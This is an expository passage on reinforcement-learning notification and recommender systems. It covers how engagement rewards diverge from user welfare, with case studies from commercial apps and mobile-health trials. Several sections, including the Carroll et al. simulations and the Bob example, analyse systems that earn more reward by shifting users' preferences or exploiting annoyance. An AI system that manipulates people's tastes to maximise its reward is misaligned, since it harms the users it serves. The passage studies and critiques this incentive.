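Another option is to fit a model that predicts how users would have responded to messages they didn't get. Lee and colleagues found that this approach can produce wrong estimates with narrow confidence intervals. They tested it on artificial data with known answers, using between 500 and 50,000 records. Of all the methods they tried, it had the narrowest intervals, about 0.017 wide, and the largest error, about 0.10. The error did not shrink with more data. On real click logs from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, its interval was about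 20 times narrower than those of the weighting methods and missed the true value. Lee and colleagues attribute the error to a model with an unsuitable form and too little data on some choices, and say a richer model could reduce it.

### What later results can repair

One argument against this pessimism is that a learner explores most at the beginning, and the slow outcomes of those early messages arrive later. If the course sends its first million messages at random, it will have about 500,000 emails and 500,000 pushes to compare a month later, even if the learner has stopped sending emails by then. This evidence helps only if the operator keeps the log and looks at it, and it goes out of date as messages wear out and users change. An early result may not last, as in the 11-month trial at a delivery app, where the system's advantage declined towards the end despite months of further data.

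Operators can also refit the reward. In the earlier example of event weights, a tap was worth 0.69 because taps were twice as common before a booking as otherwise. Suppose the learner then finds a vague message that many people tap without wanting a tutor. If taps become equally common with and without a booking, at 40% each, refitting reduces their weight to zero. If they precede only 36% of bookings and the rate without a booking stays at 40%, the weight becomes slightly negative. Either way, the vague message loses its advantage, even if nobody at the company has noticed what was wrong with it.

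Theory supports correcting the reward regularly. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model k times during reinforcement learning, each time with fresh gold labels, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same between rounds, and the replacements would not remove the loss from selecting on ordinary noise. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can keep improving the outcome by regularly changing the reward to the attributes that matter most at the time. This requires that the system does not change the world faster than the person can react, and that it does not damage neglected attributes without gaining anything on the rewarded ones. Without the second condition, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

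Both calculations assume that each correction comes from the true goal. Refitting event weights to bookings corrects the link between taps and bookings, which helps users only if the bookings leave them better off.

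## How messages change the users who answer them

The examples in the previous section gave each message a fixed open rate and a fixed effect on welfare. In practice, both change as messages accumulate, so a user's fiftieth streak warning may affect her differently from her first. Some users tire of the messages, some form habits around them, and some get annoyed and switch them off. The system then learns from the users who remain, and earlier messages have already changed how they respond. A system that plans ahead may earn more reward by changing its users than by choosing better messages for them.

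### When the same response means something else

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) defines *habituation* as a fall in responsiveness caused by frequent exposure to a stimulus. People who get many notifications pay less attention to each one and may eventually stop noticing them. Duolingo's algorithm accounts for a mild form of this by lowering the scores of templates a user has seen recently. A habit has the opposite effect on logged responses, because the user keeps responding without having to decide to.

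The two effects can cancel out. Suppose that in the first week of a course, 12 users in 100 open the evening push out of curiosity about the lesson. Ten weeks later, 5 open it out of curiosity and 7 tap it before thinking about it. The open rate is 12% in both weeks, and a learning algorithm that averages opens now has a more certain estimate of how well the push performs. But the later opens are weaker evidence of what users would want on reflection. Some of the seven may be glad to have a practice habit, but the self-control experiments mentioned earlier suggest that others may wish they could break it.

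Silence also becomes harder to interpret. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, looked for lasting effects of the prompts in HeartSteps, a six-week trial of an app that suggests short walks and stretches. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send each of 37 people a prompt. Qian estimated how much a prompt during the first five weeks changed a person's average daily step count in the sixth. A prompt at the very start added an estimated 344 steps a day. The estimate fell by 3.4 steps with each later decision point, reaching zero after about three weeks.

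With so few people, this pattern could be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from −74 to 761 for the initial effect and from −7.5 to 0.7 for the change over time. Qian suggests that, if the decline is real, some participants may have formed a habit and no longer needed prompting, while others may have tired of the messages and stopped paying attention. Both groups leave prompts unanswered, although the app has worked for the first and become a nuisance to the second. An operator can tell them apart only by also recording what people do without a prompt. A learner that counts only opens would score both as failures and try a more insistent message.

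### When annoyed users leave

Users who switch off notifications also change the data. Suppose 200 of a course's 1,000 users find its messages annoying and the other 800 are content with them. The annoyed users open 2% of messages, and each week 10% of those who still have notifications on disable them. The others open 12% and never disable notifications.

| Time | Annoyed users still reachable | All reachable users | Opens per message | Open rate |
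|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 10.0% |
| After 4 weeks | 131 | 931 | 98.6 | 10.6% |
| After 8 weeks | 86 | 886 | 97.7 | 11.0% |
| Eventually | 0 | 800 | 96.0 | 12.0% |

After eight weeks the open rate has risen by a tenth, but nobody likes the messages more. The users who left are rid of a nuisance the course created, but they will also miss any message they would have wanted. A satisfaction survey sent by push notification would show the same false improvement, because the share of satisfied users among those it reaches has risen from 80% to 90%.

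User departures can make a worse message look better. Suppose a ruder version gets the same open rates as a milder one from both annoyed users and everyone else, but leads 30% of the remaining annoyed users to disable notifications each week. After eight weeks, its overall open rate is 11.9%, compared with 11.0% for the milder version, because nearly all the people who disliked it have left. Dividing the opens by the 1,000 users who started corrects the comparison, giving 9.8% for the milder message and 9.6% for the ruder one.

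In a real app, people who stay may also lose interest. Wohllebe, Hübner and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile apps in retail*, randomly divided 17,500 users of a German retailer's app into five equal groups for seven weeks. Every group got one push notification at the start and one at the end. In between, the groups got from zero to two a week, all generic promotions. The group that got two a week lost 6.5% of its reachable users, falling from 3,500 to 3,274, while the group that got none in between lost 1.4%. Wohllebe and colleagues count these losses as uninstalls, though some of these users may only have switched notifications off.

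Here the open rate among the remaining users fell from 13.7% for the first message to 10.9% for the last in the group sent two messages a week. In the group sent no messages between those two, it rose from 14.3% to 15.4%, so the last message was not simply less attractive than the first. Fatigue among those who stayed evidently outweighed any rise caused by annoyed users leaving. The departures may still have hidden part of the decline. If all 226 people who left would have ignored the last message, only 10.2% of the original group would have opened it.

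Standard bandit models assume that a policy affects the rewards but not how long a user stays. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*. In their model, dissatisfied users may leave for good, and the learner must infer each user's type from their responses. For the case of two user types, they give an algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of users.

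Like the planners described earlier, such a learner treats losing a user only as a loss of reward. In the invented course, an annoyed user who stays yields a sixth as much reward per message as a contented one. A learner rewarded for opens therefore has the least incentive to protect the users its messages bother most.

### A year of fewer notifications at Facebook

Users may also take a long time to adjust to a better policy. Data scientists at Facebook ran an experiment that sent some users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog entry that reproduces part of the team's account, usage fell at first. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, and kept the experiment going for a year. Usage gradually recovered and ended up higher than with the normal number of notifications. Satisfaction was higher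 too. The team's explanation is that people who were interrupted less came to open Facebook more often on their own.

This result is unusually encouraging for the view that engagement and welfare go together, because it includes a report of how users felt. But the entry gives neither the number of users nor the size of any effect, so the gains could be large or barely detectable. The notifications were also both fewer and better chosen, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

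The result still casts doubt on short tests, such as the 33-day one in which Twitter gained daily users by sending every notification. Facebook's experiment would also have favoured more notifications if it had stopped early.

Planning ahead helps only if the plan extends far enough. Suppose that sending fewer notifications lowers visits by 2% at first, and that the effect rises steadily to a gain of 1% after a year and then stays there. Visits would take eight months to return to their old level. A planner with a daily discount factor of 0.99 would reject the change, because it gives a visit eight months away less than a tenth of the weight of a visit today. A planner with a factor of 0.999 would accept it, but would also need data on users who had received fewer notifications for most of a year. LinkedIn trained its first offline system on one week of logs.

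More recently, Meta reported in *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) that Instagram now favours variety when it ranks notifications, sends fewer of them and gets a higher rate of engagement. This is weaker evidence than the Facebook experiment, because dropping the least popular messages raises the average rate even if users don't notice the difference.

### Predictions that shape their own data

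Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general way to describe such feedback. They study models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for example, may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. They evaluate a model with parameters θ by its *performative risk*,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

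Here Z is one record of a user's features and response, and ℓ is the model's error on that record. D(θ) is the distribution of records that results from using the model. In ordinary machine learning, this distribution would be the same whichever model the operator used.

Suppose a course sends more push notifications when it predicts a higher open rate, and users tire of them, so the true open rate is 15% minus half the predicted rate. If the model predicts 14%, the course sends many notifications and users open 8% of them. After retraining, the model predicts 8%, the course sends fewer, and the open rate rises to 11%. The next two rounds of retraining give open rates of 9.5% and 10.25%, and the rate eventually settles at 10%, where the prediction is correct.

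Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data don't change too much when the model changes. In the example, the predictions would swing ever more widely if users tired of notifications more than twice as easily.

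A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk. At the stable point, the average squared error is 0.09. A model that predicted 20% would make the course send so many notifications that users tired of them and opened only 5%. Its prediction would be 15 percentage points too high, but its average squared error would be only 0.07, because people who ignore almost everything are easier to predict than people who sometimes respond.

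Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that stability is much easier to reach if the operator can mix several models. Their result covers any online learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero on the data it encounters. If the operator picks at random from the T models the learner has used, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T, however users react to it. This means that no single alternative model would have had a noticeably lower error on the data that the learner's own models produced.

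This explains why common learning algorithms tend not to produce runaway feedback. It also limits what an operator can learn from its logs, because a system can look close to optimal on data from tired users even when a different system would not have tired them. The theorem doesn't automatically cover the bandits described earlier, whose usual guarantees assume that each message's open rate stays fixed.

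Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, traced a feedback loop in a field experiment on a large short-video platform. The platform ran a campaign meant to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest higher than usual. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users randomly chosen for this treatment, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Their engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

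Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommendation algorithm. It had rarely shown some of these users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. The campaign supplied that data, and the algorithm then recommended more celebrity videos. As evidence, they cite changes in the kinds of videos users were shown and differences between users who had previously seen more or fewer celebrity videos.

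On this account, the campaign changed the algorithm's estimates of what people liked, while their tastes stayed the same. Luo and colleagues even regard the result as a better match between videos and viewers. But the campaign was meant to get people to rest, and by that standard it backfired. A messaging system could go wrong in the same way. If Marta taps a midnight notification that says "Time for bed", a learner rewarded for taps will raise its estimate of the reward from midnight notifications.

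### Rewards for making users more responsive

Reinforcement learning can go further, because a planner may gain reward by changing a user's tastes as well as by discovering them. Suppose Marta opens 10% of ordinary reminders. If the course sends her streak warnings instead, she opens only 4% for the first 20 evenings, but then she starts to worry about her streak and opens 20% from then on. A planner with a daily γ of 0.9 would keep sending ordinary reminders, but one with a γ of 0.99 would send the warnings, accepting fewer opens at first to make her worry. In an earlier example, the same increase in γ benefited Marta because it led the system to hold back weak messages.

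Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, examined this incentive in a simulation. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. All the users started with similar tastes, but people with tastes in other parts of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with one that considered only the next choice.

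| Policy | Engagement | Value by users' initial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The unpenalised planner pushed users towards one region of the circle and got more engagement from them there. However, the users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted policy also shifted tastes, though less strongly. The penalty in the last row discouraged the planner from moving users away from their initial tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

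The simulation shows that the incentive can matter, but not how much it matters in practice. Carroll and colleagues assumed that people adapt their tastes to what they expect to be offered, and deliberately chose a setup in which a planner would exploit this. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The short-video experiment doesn't measure it, since Luo and colleagues think the algorithm found tastes that already existed. Twitter's planner had a similar incentive, but its live test measured only behaviour, not preferences.

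*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains where the incentive to change users comes from. A system trained on engagement typically maximises a sum of rewards, each reflecting the user's state of mind at that moment. In the paper's example, Bob dislikes conspiracy content, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him some. But that first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points every time it shows him more. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will always show him the content, because the total gives no special weight to what he wanted at the start.

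A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but like the short-sighted learner, the system would then neglect later harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

### Changes a user may welcome

People often want to change, which is why Marta took up Portuguese. A year ago a radio play from Lisbon would have bored her, but now she looks forward to the next episode. A course that recommends radio plays does badly if judged by her initial tastes, and a penalty for changing users' tastes would discourage it from recommending them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that influencing the user may be the main point of educational assistants.

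They propose a test that allows some influence. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ,

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, θ is any state of mind the user could reach, and EU_θ is the expected value of a policy as judged from that state. The user as she is now must consider the policy at least as good as no system at all, and so must every version of her that could result.

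Suppose Marta could end up with either her present preferences or those she would have after a year on the course. Compared with doing nothing, she values the lessons at +2 now and would value them at +6 in a year, so they pass the test. She values the streak warnings at −3 now but would value them at +4 after a year of receiving them, because by then she would hate to lose her streak. The warnings fail the test, although she would say she favoured them if surveyed at the end of the year.

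The test can also rule out good influence. A beginner may dread speaking exercises that she will later be glad to have done, and the test would block them because she dislikes them now. A possible future Marta who had lost interest in Portuguese could likewise veto the lessons she wants now. In Bob's case, the only option that passes the test is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

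An operator would also have to know how users in each state of mind judge its policy, which a log of taps does not record. The operator could at least ask new users how they want to change. On her first day, Marta could say that she hopes to enjoy Portuguese radio and does not want to lie awake worrying about a streak.

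## Health apps whose reward is meant to benefit the user

Researchers in mobile health build messaging systems much like the one behind Marta's course, but reward them for things like extra walking or better toothbrushing. Nobody in an academic trial earns money when a participant taps a message. If these rewards also fail to track what is good for users, commercial motives can't be the whole explanation.

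### Randomising every prompt

An ordinary trial assigns each person to treatment or control once. In a *micro-randomised trial*, each person is randomised to get a prompt or not every time one might help. The first trial of HeartSteps, the walking app, did this five times a day for 42 days, or 210 times per person. If a participant averages 250 steps in the half-hours after a suggestion and 220 in the half-hours without one, the suggestions add about 30 steps per half-hour. Researchers therefore don't need to find similar users who got no message, as they would with Aampe's method.

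Each person contributes many comparisons, so a small trial can detect small effects. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), the HeartSteps team chose a sample size that would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.1, which is small by the usual conventions. The design also lets researchers test whether prompts become less effective over time. In HeartSteps, a suggestion produced fewer extra steps the longer people had been in the study.

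A micro-randomised trial can't measure how people would have done without the app, because everyone in it gets some prompts, so that comparison needs a holdout group.

### How HeartSteps allows for burden

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that the HeartSteps team designed for the app's second version using data from this trial. The participants have slightly raised blood pressure and use the app for 90 days. Each participant chooses five daily times, roughly at the morning commute, midday, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. At each time, the algorithm decides whether to suggest some activity, unless sensors indicate that the person may be driving. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

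To represent burden, the algorithm keeps a running score of recent messages, which the researchers call the *dosage*:

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95 · Xₜ + 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision,

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95 · Xₜ if it has not.

The score climbs towards 20 for someone who gets a message every time. If the messages then stop, about a sixth of the score remains after a week.

The algorithm sends a suggestion only if the expected gain in steps exceeds the expected loss later on. Like other Thompson samplers, it has a probability distribution for the gain, and it sends with probability

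P(gain > η(X)),

where η(X) is the reward that a suggestion is likely to cost in future at the current dosage. Suppose the gain has a mean of 0.10, or about 10% more steps, and a standard deviation of 0.10. If η is zero, the probability is 84%. It falls to 58% if η is 0.08 and to 16% if η is 0.20. The algorithm then keeps the result between 10% and 80%, so that it never stops exploring and researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

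Every night the algorithm recalculates η with a version of the Bellman equation, simplified by assuming that a suggestion affects the future only by raising the dosage. A full planner would also have to learn how suggestions change everything else about a person's day, which would take more than the 450 decisions available per person.

In simulations based on the first trial, 29 of 37 users got a higher total reward from this algorithm than from ordinary Thompson sampling. The burden term may not account for all of the improvement, because this algorithm is also better at handling changes in how much people walk without prompting.

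The first eight people to use the new version showed how the burden term can fail. One person's estimated gain fell below zero, yet the probability of a suggestion stayed between 20% and 40%. Another responded well at first but began to lose interest around 10 July, and the algorithm didn't really start to cut back until 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the term needed improvement and began revising the algorithm.

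The term also covers only the next few days. In all three rounds of tuning, the best discount factor was 0.9 per decision, which gives a step taken a week later about 2.5% of the weight of a step taken now. The term measures burden only as a loss of later steps, so a person who finds the suggestions tiresome but walks just as much adds nothing to η.

### Toothbrushing with a deduction

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. It comes with an electric toothbrush that records how long they brush and how hard they press. An hour before a user's usual morning and evening brushing times, an algorithm decides whether to send a message, such as feedback on recent brushing or a chance to win a gift for charity.

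Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define brushing quality as

Q = min(B − P, 180),

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P the number of seconds with too much pressure. Dentists recommend two minutes. The cap at three minutes keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush too much, a fault that the designers foresaw and could remove in advance.

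The algorithm is a bandit, so on its own it would ignore the effect of tonight's message on next week's brushing. The researchers therefore subtract a cost C from the reward whenever the app sends a message:

C = ξ₁ · 1{B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5} + ξ₂ · 1{Ā > 0.8}.

Here B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of recent decisions that led to a message, with more weight on the latest decisions. Each 1{…} equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. Experts on the team chose the thresholds because they believed that people who already brush well lose patience with messages sooner.

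Suppose ξ₁ is 15 seconds and ξ₂ is 30 seconds. For someone who averages 115 seconds of brushing and has recently received messages 60% of the time, a message has to add more than 15 seconds to be worth sending. If that share rises to 85%, it has to add more than 45 seconds. For someone who averages 60 seconds, a message is worth sending if it adds any brushing at all, until the share passes 80%. After that, it has to add more than 30 seconds.

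Trella and colleagues chose the actual values of ξ₁ and ξ₂ by testing candidates on simulated users. They built the simulation from the records of 13 people in an earlier study, none of whom had received any messages. Those records show how people brush but not how quickly they tire of prompts, so the simulation had to rely on assumptions about the latter.

The deduction depends on how many messages a user has received. The researchers include it because they expect it to produce more good brushing in the end, not because they want to measure annoyance for its own sake, and they still judge the algorithm by total brushing quality without the deduction. Even so, it protects users who are annoyed but never change their settings, whom a penalty for disabled notifications would miss.

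### What the toothbrushing algorithm learned

Oralytics ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each used it for 70 days. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, analysed the 72 whose data the system had saved correctly.

The researchers tested whether the algorithm had learned when prompts work or had merely followed chance patterns. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation, then checked whether the algorithm's estimates in the real trial stood out from those in the simulations.

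The algorithm had learned that an evening prompt helps people who have been brushing for only about 28 seconds, have had few recent prompts and didn't open the app the day before, and that a morning prompt is ineffective for people who brush for about 100 seconds, have had more prompts and did open the app. But for poor brushers in the morning who had already had several prompts, its estimate of a prompt's benefit rose steadily through the trial, and the reruns produced similar rises by chance, so the rise alone wasn't enough to show that the system was learning.

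The algorithm fitted one model to everybody's data, but this made little difference in simulations. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned about each person separately.

Trella and colleagues show that the algorithm found some structure in how people respond to prompts. They leave the main health analysis to a separate publication, so their results do not show whether people brush better with Oralytics than without it.

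### Google's trial with Fitbit users

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 13,463 American users of Google's Fitbit app to four groups for 60 days. The control group got only Fitbit's standard notifications, which already include reminders to move. The other three groups also got one motivational nudge a day, at 6 AM or 3 PM, on one of six themes such as planning or ability. The system chose the time and theme at random for one group and used answers to an initial survey for another. For the last group, a contextual bandit chose among the 12 combinations of time and theme.

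The bandit's reward was the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after the nudge. If someone who normally took 5,000 steps took 5,500 after a nudge, the reward was 0.1. The table shows differences in average daily steps, adjusted for each person's steps in the month before the trial.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit vs no nudges | +296 | +210 |
| Bandit vs random nudges | +218 | +147 (not significant) |
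| Bandit vs survey-based nudges | +238 | +135 (not significant) |
| Random vs no nudges | +78 (not significant) | +63 (not significant) |
| Survey-based vs no nudges | +58 (not significant) | +75 (not significant) |

The gain of 210 steps is about 4% of what participants walked before the trial, or roughly two minutes of walking. Lee and colleagues argue that it could matter across a large population if it lasted, but it is unclear whether it would. The estimate was smaller in the second month, when the bandit had more data, although the bandit's advantage did not decline significantly in a separate model of the daily figures.

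The evidence is also weaker than it may appear from the table. The researchers chose four primary comparisons in advance, all for the second month, and none was significant. The bandit's advantage over no nudges was not one of the four. Its advantage over random nudges in month 2 could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 300 steps. The analysis covers only the 7,711 participants who met the age and activity criteria and had enough step data. They made up 59% of the bandit's group but 55% of the control group, so the people left in the two groups may have differed.

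People without nudges increased their steps too, by 390 a day in the first month, which is more than any difference between the groups. The HeartSteps pilot had no group without nudges. Its eight users took an average of 125 more steps in the half-hours after decision times than they had in their first week, when they got no suggestions. Some of that increase might have happened without the suggestions.

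If the random nudges added as little as the table suggests, many of them were probably wasted. The bandit couldn't have learned this because it had to send one every day. Its reward also had no term for the burden on users.

Participants could give each nudge a thumbs up or down. They liked the ability theme best, with 90% positive ratings, and the bandit sent it more often than random selection would have. The reward was therefore consistent with users' opinions in this case, although the ratings came only from people who chose to give them. An exit survey was less informative, because many respondents in the control group endorsed the nudges without ever having received one. Of those who answered, 49% of the control group said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family, compared with 78% of the bandit's group.

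*NudgeRank* (2024) describes a similar 12-week comparison of one automated nudge a day with none, in Singapore's Healthy 365 app. It also relates the number of nudges people opened to how active they were. People who open more nudges may already be keener on exercise, so this relation is weak evidence of what the nudges achieved. The statistical test for differences between the groups was one-tailed, so it could show that nudges increased activity but not that they reduced it.

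### A reward based on how people feel

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists three possible rewards for the walking app HeartSteps: steps after a suggestion, how people feel about being active, and engagement with the app. If a health app used engagement, it would have the same kind of reward that commercial systems start with.

Some of the HeartSteps researchers designed their next trial, ADAPT, to reward its learning algorithm according to patients' scores on a weekly questionnaire about how it feels to be physically active. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* that they chose this reward because people who enjoy activity are more likely to keep it up. The trial was due to begin in autumn 2026, and about 75 cardiac rehabilitation patients will use the algorithm for 36 weeks.

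This brings the reward closer to reported well-being but makes it much harder to learn from. For each person, the algorithm can make 12 decisions a week, or 432 over the trial, but gets at most 36 weekly scores. In some weeks, people will answer only a short version of the questionnaire, or none of it, and the algorithm will have to estimate the score from other data.

In simulations based on 28 people from an earlier trial, a standard learner did no better than sending suggestions at random. The only version that did better split each weekly score among that week's decisions, using measurements taken soon after each decision, including steps over the next four hours and how people expected to feel about activity. The improvement was small unless the simulation assumed that suggestions had large effects. The weekly score was the more meaningful reward, but it was useful only when combined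 with these faster proxies. It still sets the total to be shared out, which limits the damage if the proxies are misleading.

ADAPT also estimates how useful people find the app, since too many suggestions may make it seem less so. Its reward for a week is

R = Y + γU′ − U,

where Y is the estimated questionnaire score, U the app's perceived usefulness at the start of the week, and U′ its usefulness a week later. This looks like a price for burden, but over a long series of weeks the discounted usefulness terms cancel out, apart from the starting value. They can speed up learning without changing which policy is best in the long run. An irritating suggestion therefore counts against a policy only if it eventually makes people feel worse about being active.

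### What these rewards still leave out

A user can score well on any of these rewards and be no better off. If a HeartSteps suggestion prompts someone to take her planned 6 PM walk at 3 PM instead, the reward goes up but her daily total doesn't. The 24-hour window in Google's trial avoids much of this problem but gives a noisier signal. Neither reward measures whether walking made a user's sore knee worse.

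Even a real increase in steps is not itself an improvement in health. HeartSteps recruits people with raised blood pressure, but its learning algorithm receives no blood pressure readings. Lee and Kosorok (2026) point out in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* that an app can automatically record activity after a prompt, while broader health outcomes are harder to assess. Step counts must meet the same conditions as taps and bookings to be a good surrogate.

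Health is also only part of welfare. Someone might brush perfectly because the app has made them anxious about their teeth, and Oralytics would count that as a success. ADAPT's reward would probably reflect it if the suggestions made walking feel like a chore, but not if they spoiled an evening with friends.

The table compares the four systems on the two points where their designs differ most from each other.

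| System | What counts as burden in the reward | What stays random |
|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, second version | Expected loss of later steps | Whether to send, with a probability of 10–80% |
| Oralytics | A deduction after many recent messages | Whether to send |
| Google's Fitbit trial | Nothing | Some choices of theme and time, but never whether to send |
| ADAPT (planned) | Expected harm to later feelings about activity | Whether to send, with a probability of 10–90% |

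In all four, researchers picked the goal. *Evaluating PEARL* (Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2024), the protocol for Google's trial, states the trial's aim as the effect on users' step count. Participants agreed to join a study of physical activity or dental care, so they probably shared the goal. Marta, by contrast, never agreed to a system that tries to sell her tutoring sessions. But joining a study did not let participants choose their own goals, so someone who mainly wants to sleep better, or to keep up with her grandchildren, gets the same reward function as everyone else.

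As described earlier, LinkedIn and Douyin also penalise burden on users. HeartSteps and Oralytics are more carefully designed, because they count recent messages instead of waiting for people to leave. But they penalise burden for the same reason a company that plans ahead would, which is that tired users respond less.

Continued randomisation is easier for a company to copy. If the earlier course with a million users adopted HeartSteps' minimum of 10%, 100,000 people would get emails instead of about 3,000. The standard error of the difference in retention between the two channels would be about 0.16 percentage points, small enough to reveal the harm from the push notifications. Collecting this evidence also burdens some users. Under the same minimum, the HeartSteps participant who had stopped responding would still get a suggestion every two days on average, even if the algorithm calculated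 that the suggestion had no chance of helping.

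## Ways to bring welfare evidence into the loop

ADAPT's designers plan to base its reward on how patients say they feel about being active. Video platforms already train ranking systems on users' answers to one-tap surveys.

### Training a model on survey answers

Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how engineers reduce each answer to a yes or a no and train a small model to predict it from the main ranking system's predictions. The model can then estimate an answer for any viewer and any video, although most viewers never see the survey. The ranking system modestly boosts videos with high estimates and moves those with low estimates down.

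Facebook previously used rules to guess people's interests from their behaviour. Viewers confirmed only 48.3% of the matches those rules identified, compared with 63.2% for the new model, so more than a third of the new model's matches were still wrong. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese app Kuaishou trains its ranking model using answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears in about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the viewers who see it tap it, which gives at most one answer per 10,000 views. If one model learned from all the data together, clicks and watch times would outweigh these few answers. A separate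 part of the network therefore learns from the surveys alone, and training then pulls the main ranking model towards its preferences. In week-long tests in two settings, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and time in the app rose by 0.4% and 0.3%.

In both companies' tests, satisfaction and engagement rose together. But a company has more reason to launch and publicise a change that raises both than one that raises satisfaction but lowers engagement, so these results don't show how often the two conflict.

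The choice of question matters too. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questions on a large social media platform, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, which comes fairly close to considered preference. Another asked about interests, and the third asked how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model of next-day retention improved from 78% to 83% accuracy when it included answers to the question about returning, but stayed at 78% when it included answers to the question about whether the video was worth the viewer's time.

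The researchers, who work at Meta, therefore built the question about returning into the ranking. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. An operator that wanted to improve welfare might instead conclude from the comparison that, if knowing a video was worth someone's time doesn't help to predict whether she comes back the next day, next-day retention is a poor guide to which videos are worth people's time. An operator that chose survey questions by how well they predict retention would discard the question that could reveal this.

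Li and colleagues checked the Kuaishou survey in a similar way. They found that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual with the video in question, and took this agreement as evidence that the survey was valid. But the most useful answers for a welfare check are those that don't match behaviour. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a follow-up about bias in satisfaction labels, lists retention, time in the app, watch time and likes among its "user satisfaction metrics", so its evaluation again relies on engagement.

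These examples are all video feeds, but Marta's course could also ask a few randomly chosen users whether a message was worth the interruption, predict how other users would answer, and add the predictions to its reward. The predictions would still be a proxy for welfare, so the course would have to keep collecting answers about the messages the algorithm had learned to send. The answers also couldn't show whether sending nothing would have been better, because nobody can rate a message they didn't get. The course could ask a question such as "Are you happy with how you spent this evening?" whether or not a user got a message, but it would need many more answers to detect the effect of one message.

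### The Audited Surrogate Bandit

Suppose the course sends a million messages a year and can measure, for only 10,000 of them, how glad the user was on reflection to have received the message, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and Kosorok propose a method for using this limited number of measurements, the *Audited Surrogate Bandit*. It starts by giving a weight to each policy in a list of candidates, then follows five steps for every message.

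1. It picks an action at random, favouring actions that highly weighted policies recommend, with a little extra exploration.
2. It observes the surrogate, such as whether Marta taps. By then it is too late to change the action.
3. It sets a probability ρ of measuring the true outcome. This probability is higher if the candidate policies disagree about what to send her, and if the tap leaves a lot of doubt about how glad she is.
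4. It calculates a corrected outcome, Φ = h + (Q/ρ)(Y − h), where h is the outcome it predicts from the surrogate, Y is the true outcome, and Q is 1 if it measures Y and 0 if it doesn't.
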